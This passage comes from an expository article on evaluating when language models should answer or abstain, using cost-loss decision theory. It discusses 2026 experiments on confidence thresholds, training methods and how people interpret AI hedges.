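The tie is more than twice as high on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions. The models made many more errors there, so withholding an answer was more likely to prevent one. Because the tie depends on both the method and the questions, a developer shouldn't apply it to a new subject without testing. The tie is also uncertain on the original questions. Şenol's 95% interval for the reduction in errors on TruthfulQA runs from 2.7 to 6.0 points, and that uncertainty alone would put the tie anywhere from 0.22 to 0.48. None of these figures include the extra computing for self-questioning,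 which takes three calls to the model instead of one.

### Checks that can fail or come in grades

So far, checking has always removed the whole loss. Suppose instead that a check catches a fraction d of errors, and let e be the chance that the answer is wrong. Relying on the answer has an expected loss of eL. Checking costs C and leaves a loss of (1 − d)eL, so it pays when

e > α/d.

A user with α = 0.2 whose checks catch 80% of errors should behave like a user with α = 0.25 and perfect checks. One ratio still describes this user if the catch rate d is the same for every question. But d may vary, because a wrong answer plausible enough for the model to give could also fool the person checking it.

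Abstentions need a different correction, because a user who gets "I don't know" has to look elsewhere, and the other source may be wrong too, with probability f. The penalty for an abstention is then α + f instead of α. For a pharmacist with α = 0.01 and a reference book that is wrong 0.5% of the time, the penalty is 0.015. If a model's error rate falls below that of the reference, even the most cautious user should rely on the model, because looking elsewhere would take more effort and go wrong more often.

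Users can also choose between more and less thorough checks. Suppose a full check costs 0.10L and catches every error, while a quick check costs 0.01L and catches 60% of them. The expected costs, in units of L, are e for relying on the answer, 0.01 + 0.4e for a quick check and 0.10 for a full check. The user should rely on the answer when e is below about 0.017, check it quickly when e is between 0.017 and 0.225, and check it fully above that. These cutoffs correspond to confidence thresholds of about 98% and 78%, and no single ratio gives both.

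This is less of a problem for value curves than it seems. At any e, the user's lowest expense is a weighted average of the expenses of two simple cost-loss users, one with α ≈ 0.017 (weight 0.6) and one with α = 0.225 (weight 0.4). This works for any number of actions, as long as the only uncertainty is whether the answer is right. A stated confidence can serve this user well, but a confidence target can't because it has only one threshold.

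Decisions that depend on more than a yes-or-no event need a more general method. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) allows any set of actions and any table of losses. It also tests decision calibration, which is whether the losses a user expects from the forecasts match the actual losses. A value curve counts only the actual losses, so a user could show a gain on the curve and still be badly wrong about how much to set aside for errors.

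### Users who dislike risk

In *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023) object that relative economic value assumes a yes-or-no decision, the cost-loss model and a risk-neutral user. They developed an alternative, relative utility value, for forecasts of river flow. The analyst specifies the available decisions, the damage from each outcome and how strongly the user dislikes risk. The metric compares the benefit of the forecast with that of perfect information, much as relative economic value does.

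For a single choice between relying and checking, risk aversion changes the ratio but not the form of the rule. If u(W) is how much the user values having wealth W, checking pays when

e > [u(W) − u(W − C)] / [u(W) − u(W − L)].

The right-hand side is a cost-loss ratio measured in utility instead of money. If a check costs $100 and an error costs $800, α = 0.125 in dollars. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, the ratio is almost exactly 0.125 for someone with $100,000 but about 0.065 for someone with $1,000. The poorer user should therefore rely only on answers with more than a 93.5% chance of being right, compared with 87.5% for the richer one.

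The cost-loss model can therefore account for risk aversion, but the ratio becomes harder to measure. An evaluator needs to know the user's wealth and attitude to risk as well as C and L, and the ratio changes after each large loss. In *Software library to quantify the value of forecasts for decision-making*, Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that relative utility value is fairly complex to implement and needs more inputs than relative economic value. An evaluator whose benchmark covers millions of unknown users would mostly have to guess those inputs.

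### Long answers

Most of the answers discussed so far make one claim, but a biography or a legal memo makes many, some of which may be false. In their framework, Kalai and colleagues count a response with any falsehood as an error, though they concede that it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A reader who only wants the date of birth faces a 2% risk of error, while an editor who will publish the whole text faces about a 33% risk of printing at least one falsehood. Neither 98% nor 67% would be a suitable confidence for both.

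Stating a confidence for each claim would let the reader and the editor each apply their own thresholds to the claims they use. But claims can have different stakes even for one user. A wrong middle name might matter little to the editor, while a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime might lead to a lawsuit. A single α for the editor would therefore be too high for one claim and too low for the other.

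### Losses that compound

The cost-loss model adds up the losses from separate errors, which describes some disasters poorly. A second storm can do more damage than the first if it hits a city whose defenses are already weakened. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, a 2026 World Bank working paper by Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, adds two penalties to relative economic value. One increases the loss when forecasts miss several events in a row. The other represents users who lose trust after repeated false alarms.

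They apply this method to cities exposed to natural hazards and compare two forecasting systems from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one based on physics and one on AI. In some cities in Southern Europe, the physics-based system caught more events, so it was the better choice when protection was cheap. The AI system raised fewer false alarms, so it suited users with higher protection costs. The results depended heavily on the assumptions about compounding losses, penalties and prevention costs, which often changed the conclusions one would draw from forecasting skill alone.

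AI answers can compound too, for example when an engineer uses two of them in the same design. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the other. One error costs L, but two together cost 5L because the design fails completely. The engineer's α is 0.23, so the simple rule is to rely on both answers, since 0.2 is less than 0.23. The actual expected expenses are:

| Choice | Expense in units of L |
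|---|---|
| Rely on both answers | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2² = 0.52 |
| Check one and rely on the other | 0.23 + 0.2 = 0.43 |
| Check both | 2 × 0.23 = 0.46 |

The best choice is to check one answer and rely on the other, even though they are equally doubtful. No threshold applied to each answer separately could produce this result. Two correct confidence figures wouldn't be quite enough either, because the engineer also needs to know whether the errors tend to occur together. If they always did, the average loss from relying on both answers would be 5 × 0.2 = 1, nearly twice the loss when the errors are independent.

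## Whether models adjust their answers to stated stakes

A pharmacist who knows that α is 0.01 could put a confidence threshold of 0.99 in the prompt and have the model abstain below it. This works only if the threshold makes the model more cautious. If the model would answer at 60% confidence regardless, the pharmacist gets the same doubtful answers as before and may trust them more, because the prompt required near-certainty.

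If the model states a probability instead, the pharmacist or a line of code can apply the threshold. The model then doesn't need to respond to stakes, but its stated probability has to be informative. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on which approach works better.

### The RiskEval test

In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced a test called RiskEval in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told each model that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, then asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. They varied only λ, from 0.1 to 100. They tested ten models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 128 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K.

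The model should answer when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), by the earlier conversion. This threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The prompt doesn't give the thresholds, so the model has to work them out.

Policy consistency is the share of a model's decisions that match this rule, given the confidence it stated. Normalized regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when a decision breaks the rule, and zero otherwise. A model that gives 80% confidence and answers at λ = 10 has a regret of 0.91 − 0.80 = 0.11, which is its expected loss in units of L. Wang and colleagues divide the points by 1 + λ to get normalized utility, which is also in units of L.

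The models' abstention rates barely changed with the penalty for wrong answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, they still answered almost every question at penalties where they should have declined most of them. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is correct, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

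The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. The table gives results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Utility if the model decides | Utility if the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
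| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.26 | 0.16 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule helped every model, but every utility figure is still below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. The same is true of the other four models. A user with stakes this high would have done better to look everything up, with or without the rule. GPT-5-nano gained the most because its confidence was usually far below the threshold, so the rule withheld nearly all its answers. Averaged over all penalties, only Gemini 3 Flash scored above zero, at 0.005.

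Policy consistency can also be misleading, because it is measured against a model's stated confidence even when that confidence is inaccurate. A model that claims 95% confidence in a wrong answer follows the rule by answering at λ = 10. This helps explain how Gemini 2.5 Flash could be the most consistent model and still perform so badly. GPT-5-nano had the most regret partly because it expressed the most doubt.

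The rule was more useful on GPQA Diamond, where it raised GPT-5-nano's average utility over all penalties from 0.156 to 0.264. On GSM8K it made almost no difference, and it slightly lowered the average utility of GPT-5-nano (from 0.434 to 0.425), whose stated confidence was mostly too low.

### Why the leading models moved more

In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to score above zero at high thresholds. In both experiments, models answered too often when errors were heavily penalized, but the results differ on whether models respond to the stated stakes at all.

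One possible reason is that Kalai and colleagues tested the developers' leading models, while RiskEval's set includes many smaller ones. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried the *Nature* wording on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Moon compared four small models on short factual questions similar to those in *Nature*, and none abstained detectably more often at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75.

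The prompts also differed. The *Nature* prompt stated the threshold and told the model to abstain below it. RiskEval gave only the points and asked for the model's "best answer", which may encourage answering. Moon found that wording can matter far more than the threshold. The table shows average abstention rates for 12 versions of small models, with and without a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

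| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line at t = 0.75 raised abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered it. Comparing only the first and last cells of the table could therefore make these models' response to stakes look stronger than it is. Adding the line can't explain the trend in *Nature*, though, because the wording there stayed the same from 0.5 to 0.9 and only the number changed.

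The *Nature* prompt also offered credit for abstaining, while RiskEval's included a penalty for errors. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results with penalties.

The last difference is the type of question. It may be easier for a model to detect that it can't recall a fact than to detect an error in a long derivation. Neither experiment tested this, and nobody seems to have varied all four factors separately on the same leading models. The models in these experiments were released before the second half of 2026, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

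A model can adjust in the right direction and still abstain too often. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

Moon also tested whether small models could apply a threshold when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. The prompt showed each model its own answer, the probability that it was right, and the scoring rule. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 small versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but it seems to have made little use of this ability when it had to judge its own answers. In that case, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only about 3 points.

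### Changing the prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve models' decisions through the prompt alone. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence, announces the payoffs, and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess, to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

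The table shows the effect of removing each part of the prompt for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% |

The full prompt made GPT-5 mini more selective, but not selective enough for the stated payoffs. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it beats the 0.4 points for abstaining only when p is above 0.7. Only 64% of the model's answers were right. It earned about 0.34 points per question, but would have earned 0.40 by abstaining on every question. The other two models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, also got fewer than 70% of their answers right.

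Zong and colleagues then multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The table's fourth column, which isn't in their paper, gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
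| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

A penalty of 100 should have stopped nearly all answers, but it changed almost nothing. The large reward for abstaining did reduce answering, but not enough. Abstaining earned 40 times as many points as a right answer, so the model should never have answered, yet it still gave about two-thirds as many right answers as before.

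GPT-5 mini seems to respond more to how attractive the prompt makes abstaining sound than to the arithmetic. Moon's results fit this, although changing the credit from 0.5 to 0.9 had little effect on small models. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and varied the stated penalty from 0.5 to 2 points. According to Moon, they too found that the instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. That was a fairly mild test of stakes, because a right answer was supposedly worth 4 points and the implied threshold rose only from 11% to 33%.

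Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with an external rule that keeps the answers with the highest stated confidence. When both methods answered the same share of questions, 36% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong with the prompt and 32% with the rule. The prompt did slightly better than the rule for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better for Llama 3 8B (52% wrong against 57%). So a prompt can improve a model's choice of which answers to withhold, even if it doesn't get the model to the right threshold.

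### Training a model to follow a threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on the scoring rule itself. They picked a random confidence target t for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and used the scoring rule for that target as the reward. This failed to make the model adjust to the target. It abstained more overall, even at t = 0, but about equally often at every target.

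*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause in the training method, GRPO. GRPO has a model answer each question several times. It subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

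Suppose a model gives three right answers and one wrong one. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 1, 1, 1 and −9. After subtracting the average, the wrong answer gets −1.5 in the first case and −7.5 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into −1.73. The size of the penalty has no effect when a group contains only two kinds of outcome, and groups with all three kinds were rare.

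He and his colleagues therefore skipped the division. But the penalty then grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few questions with high thresholds could dominate the training. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. In cost-loss terms, the payoffs start in units of C and end in units of L, which doesn't change the best decision.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 math and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is by far the clearest response to a stated threshold in any of these experiments, although at 0.9 the answers were still less reliable than the threshold required.

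For comparison, they trained the same model to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. The training used the reward of Damani and colleagues, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. They scored both methods in units of L and averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Applying the threshold afterwards was slightly better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), but training the decision was slightly better with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). All four scores were negative on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions.

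The trained decision allowed finer control. The model that stated its confidence used only multiples of 10%, so no external rule could separate answers with a 91% chance of being right from those with a 99% chance. The model trained to decide responded to thresholds in steps of 0.01, at least on competition math. But the researchers tested it only up to 0.95, which is too low for the pharmacist.

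Caution learned in training can also fail when the threshold or the wording of the prompt changes. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. Training at four thresholds mostly fixed this. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to a prompt with a threshold of 0.75 made both versions answer more than 90% of the questions, up from 5% or less. Moon used a different training method from He and colleagues, whose model might be more robust.

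A model trained with a single penalty doesn't have to tell thresholds apart, but the training doesn't reliably produce the intended level of caution. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small model that got 70% of its answers to school math problems right before training, so answering broke even at a penalty of 2.3. At a penalty of 2.9, the trained model still answered 94% of problems, because training quickly raised its accuracy above the 75% it needed to break even. At 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and it stopped answering altogether, presumably giving up some problems that it could have solved almost every time.

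### Applying the threshold outside the model

After their first attempt failed, Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of model to state its confidence and left the threshold to an external rule. Their main reward was again the one from Damani and colleagues.

The researchers measured how much abstaining improved the ratio of right to wrong answers on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, averaged over all thresholds. An answer with confidence p clears a fraction p of evenly spread thresholds, so the improvement equals the average confidence in right answers divided by the average confidence in wrong ones. This figure was about 2.2 for the trained 4-billion-parameter model and 1.2 for GPT-5 (0.806 and 0.207 on the researchers' logarithmic scale), so the small model was much better at signaling which of its answers were wrong.

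GPT-5 is still more useful than the small model. It got 68% of the problems right, against 38.5% for the small model. By the earlier formula, evenly spread users save half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score, or 0.24L per question with GPT-5 and 0.11L with the small model. A closely related version of the small model, also trained only on math, had a much lower calibration error on SimpleQA than the untrained model (0.46 against 0.82). But it got only 6% of those questions right, and its average user would still have done better to check every answer.

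In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues took the separation further. They first trained models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining. A separate program then estimated each answer's probability of being right and withheld the answer if that estimate fell below an adjustable cut-off. Their best estimator was a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

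They compared the new method with three methods that train a model to abstain, using three models and three sets of factual questions. In each comparison, they set the cut-off so that both systems answered the same share of questions. The new method's error rate was lower on average by 1.5, 8.1 and 9.4 percentage points. The smallest gain was over TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. That gain was inconsistent, as the new method had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and did slightly worse on average with two of the three models.

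TruthRL's advantage over ordinary filtering came from better answers, not better decisions about what to withhold. The original model would have wrongly answered about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined. An external filter on the original model, which sampled ten more answers and checked how far they agreed in meaning, did about as well, at 85%.

TruthRL was also hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained it with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which imply confidence thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The three resulting versions of Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of one set of trivia questions. By contrast, an external cut-off lets a developer choose almost any answer rate without retraining.

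However, choosing an answer rate is easier than serving a user with a given α, because applying the user's threshold requires recalibrated scores. Moon shows that recalibration can fail when the questions come from a different dataset. When the correction came from the same dataset as the questions, small models with an external threshold answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Users did better at each threshold than if they had looked everything up, though only barely at 0.9. When the correction came from TriviaQA and the questions from PopQA, which has more obscure ones, the models answered 29% at 0.75, and users would have done better to look everything up.

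Some researchers limit the average error rate instead of setting a threshold for each answer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model's confidence scores for several such limits at once, so that users with different tolerances for error can use the same scores. But a set of answers can meet such a limit and still include some that a cost-loss user should check. Suppose a system gives 80 answers that are each 99% likely to be right and 20 that are each 60% likely. About 91% are right overall, which meets a 10% limit on errors, but a user with α = 0.1 should check the 20 doubtful answers, because relying on one costs 0.4L on average and checking it costs 0.1L.

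## Whether people act on hedges as the model assumes

Software can apply a threshold exactly, but a person who reads "probably" or "70% sure" has to apply it by judgment. The person may misjudge what probability the hedge was meant to convey, or may understand it correctly and still make the wrong choice. Weather research is most informative about the second mistake, because experimenters can give people exact probabilities and watch what they do.

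### False alarms and compliance

Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each spend an hour, worth $10, answering the boy's cry, so the cost C is $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss L is $600. The ratio α = C/L is therefore 0.1, and the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his cries could then be false alarms. The villagers in the fable stopped coming at a false-alarm rate of about 67%.

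Roulston and Smith therefore add a compliance rate k, the chance that a user acts on a warning. If the event has probability p, the average expense after a warning is

kC + (1 − k)pL.

If k is fixed, the forecaster should still warn when p is above α. The answer changes if people comply less when they get more false alarms. In the simplest version, forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and compliance equals the warning threshold w, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% compliance. The average expense, in units of L, is

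½ + αw(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2,

which is lowest at

w = [2α + √(4α² − 6α + 3)]/3.

The best threshold for warning is about 58% when α is tiny and 59% when α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, warning at 59% instead of 10% cuts the expense from 0.46 to 0.33. If everyone complied, warning at 10% would cut it to about 0.10, so the higher threshold removes only about a third of the expense that poor compliance adds.

Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which looks too high for such dangerous weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that poor compliance might justify it. But they assumed, rather than measured, the link between false alarms and compliance, which they call poorly understood. They also find that a higher threshold saves less than 5% when the event is rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms.

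A hedge is a warning that an answer may be wrong, so it is a false alarm when the answer turns out to be right. If a model adds the same caution to every answer with less than 99% confidence, to suit pharmacists, most of its cautions will probably be false alarms and readers may learn to skip them. Roulston and Smith's reasoning implies that the developer should make the model hedge less often than pharmacists need. Stating a number with each answer might avoid this compromise, since readers can tell 98% from 60%.

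### Decisions with and without probabilities

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested both remedies in experiments supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company. For each simulated night, they saw a forecast low temperature and either spent $1,000 on salt or risked a $6,000 penalty if the road froze. They earned a little real money if they finished with enough of their budget. Since α was 1/6, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

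The first experiment had 304 participants in four groups. One group saw only the temperature. The second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and the third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth got advice from a decision aid that followed the 17% rule. To remove luck from the results, LeClerc charged each decision its expected cost, which was $1,000 for salting and $6,000 times the chance of freezing for not salting.

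The table shows results for the more accurate of two sets of forecasts, from participants who saw that set first. The expenses are calculated from LeClerc's figures for how far each group fell short of the best possible result.

| Forecast | Average expense per night | Salted at a 10–16% chance | Failed to salt at a 17–23% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,064 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $1,051 | 22% | 51% |
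| With a percentage | $1,015 | 10% | 65% |
| With a frequency | $1,013 | 21% | 54% |

Following the 17% rule would have cost $924 a night, so probabilities removed about a third of the avoidable expense. Participants who had them also trusted the forecasts more. But even the groups with probabilities would have done slightly better by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night, which would have cost $1,000. A value curve would show these forecasts saving $76 a night compared with always salting, but on average the participants saved none of that.

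The last two columns show where the percentage group went wrong. They rarely salted when they shouldn't have, but they too often didn't salt when the probability was just above 17%. The 20 who described a probability cut-off put it at 31% on average. Of the 226 participants whose strategies LeClerc classified, only two mentioned anything like a cost-loss ratio. An AI user with the same stakes and the same habit would rely on answers with a 70% chance of being right, when they should require at least 83%.

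The advice was correct, but participants abandoned it after only three nights on average. The aid recommended salt on 42 of the 60 nights in this set, and the road didn't freeze on 25 of those 42. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the reasoning behind the advice to some participants, but this made no significant difference to their expenses.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) also describes a later experiment that tested Roulston and Smith's remedy directly. The penalty was now $5,000, so α was 0.2, and the aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% lowered the average expense from $1,050 to $1,033, a difference that was not statistically significant. Showing the probability alongside advice given at the 20% threshold lowered the average expense to $991 and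 made participants more likely to follow the advice.

This was a weak test of whether fewer false alarms restore trust, because the false-alarm rate fell only from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest. Adding the probability had a clearer benefit, but the group with both advice and probabilities saved only about $9 a night over always salting, compared with the $80 that perfect use of the advice would have saved.

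The participants were students playing a game for small sums, and people with more at stake might learn the rule. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that people benefit from numbers whether or not they have higher education, but that the numbers have to suit the decision they are making.

### Reading hedges in words

Chatbots often hedge in words, so users can misread how likely an answer is to be right, as well as act on that likelihood differently than the scoring model assumes. LeClerc cites research in which people took "probable" to mean anything from about 50% to 95%.

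Small changes in a hedge's wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this in a simulated trivia task by varying the phrase before the answer. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". They relied on only 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", so this hedge worked almost like an abstention. Every published rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

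Those answers didn't come from a real model. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The 301 participants read them and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which participants didn't see.

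The main measure was how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%, and mostly overestimated how reliable the answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information that their default wording left out, and the three phrases conveyed some of it.

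On multiple-choice questions, participants also had to give their own answers, and better hedges did not make these more accurate. This isn't surprising, because participants mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model and were supposed to use only what they knew and the model's response. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

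### Hedges when people can check

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could check any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

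Participants who saw unhedged answers got 64% of the questions right, compared with 73% in the first-person group and 68% in the impersonal group, though the second increase was not statistically significant. A group with no AI got 74% right and took 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for those who saw unhedged answers. About 93% of the group with no AI reported searching the internet for themselves, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

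The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges helped because participants trusted a poor system too much and any caution made them trust it less, not because the hedges showed them which answers to check. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much people would gain from well-calibrated hedges.

It does allow a rough comparison between hedging and saying nothing. The first two columns of the table give the share of participants whose final answer was right. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the probability of being right that the AI's answer must exceed for showing it to produce more right final answers than showing no answer.

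| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Better than no answer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 78% | 65% | – |
| Unhedged answer | 89% | 33% | 75% |
| First-person hedge | 89% | 52% | 53% |
| Impersonal hedge | 83% | 48% | 76% |

By this estimate, a developer could reasonably show an answer with a 60% chance of being right if it has a first-person hedge, but should withhold it without one. The figures are very uncertain because they come from eight questions and assume people would behave the same way with a more accurate system. They also count only right answers, not time. The group without AI was faster, so a user in a hurry might prefer an abstention even above these thresholds.

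### What a misread hedge costs

Suppose an answer hedged with "probably" has a 70% chance of being right, but the user takes the hedge to mean 90%. A user with t = 0.8 then relies on the answer, at an average loss of 0.3L. The loss from checking would have been 0.2L, so the misreading adds 0.1L, or half the loss from a check.

Not everyone loses. A misreading matters only to users whose threshold lies between the probability the model meant and the one they read.

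| User | Read as 70% | Read as 90% | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| t = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| t = 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| t = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In general, if a hedge meant as probability p is read as r, a user whose threshold t lies between p and r loses the distance from t to p. Averaged over users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the loss is (r − p)²/2, or 0.02L here. These users would lose the same amount if the model had stated 90% instead of 70%, an error for which the Brier score would add twice as much on average.

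Misreading 70% as 90% reduces the average saving only slightly, because most users would make the same choice at either probability. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they save an average of 0.225L from the misread answer, compared with 0.245L if they read it correctly and nothing if the model abstains. Abstaining is better than the misread answer only for users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

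The same trade-off applies to a whole set of answers. In the earlier example with three levels of confidence, 30% of the answers had a 70% chance of being right. If everyone reads the mark on those answers as 90%, a user with α = 0.2 loses an extra 0.03 per question. Withholding all answers below 80% would prevent this, but a user with α = 0.5 would then lose an extra 0.06 per question. If these are the only two kinds of user and L is the same for both, withholding is better when more than two-thirds of them have α = 0.2.

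### Withholding the answer or improving the hedge

The case for abstention is strongest when users are cautious and tend to ignore warnings. LeClerc's participants ignored correct advice, but users can't rely on an answer the model never gave. Results from Kim and colleagues' group without AI also suggest that people look things up when they have to.

However, abstention can withhold many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with well-calibrated confidence has to discard over half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If the 5% refers to the answers it still gives, the model would withhold about 60 of every 100 answers, and about 37 of those 60 would have been right. By Chow's reasoning, withholding them helps only users with α below about 0.38. Users with a higher α would be better off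 getting all 100 answers, even without hedges.

Developers can also try to make hedges harder to misread. The simplest way is to give the confidence as a number, such as 70%. A developer could instead measure how people read each phrase and choose one they take to mean 70%. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides a collection of uncertain answers, written by a language model and annotated by people, that developers could use for this.

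How people respond to a phrase also depends on where they see it. In the trivia task, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", whereas Kim and colleagues' participants ended up agreeing with 73% of answers with a similar first-person hedge. Some of this gap arises because agreement isn't the same as reliance. People can agree with an answer after checking it, and even the group without AI agreed with the system 58% of the time. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that people will respond to a phrase in a pharmacy tool as they did in a trivia game.

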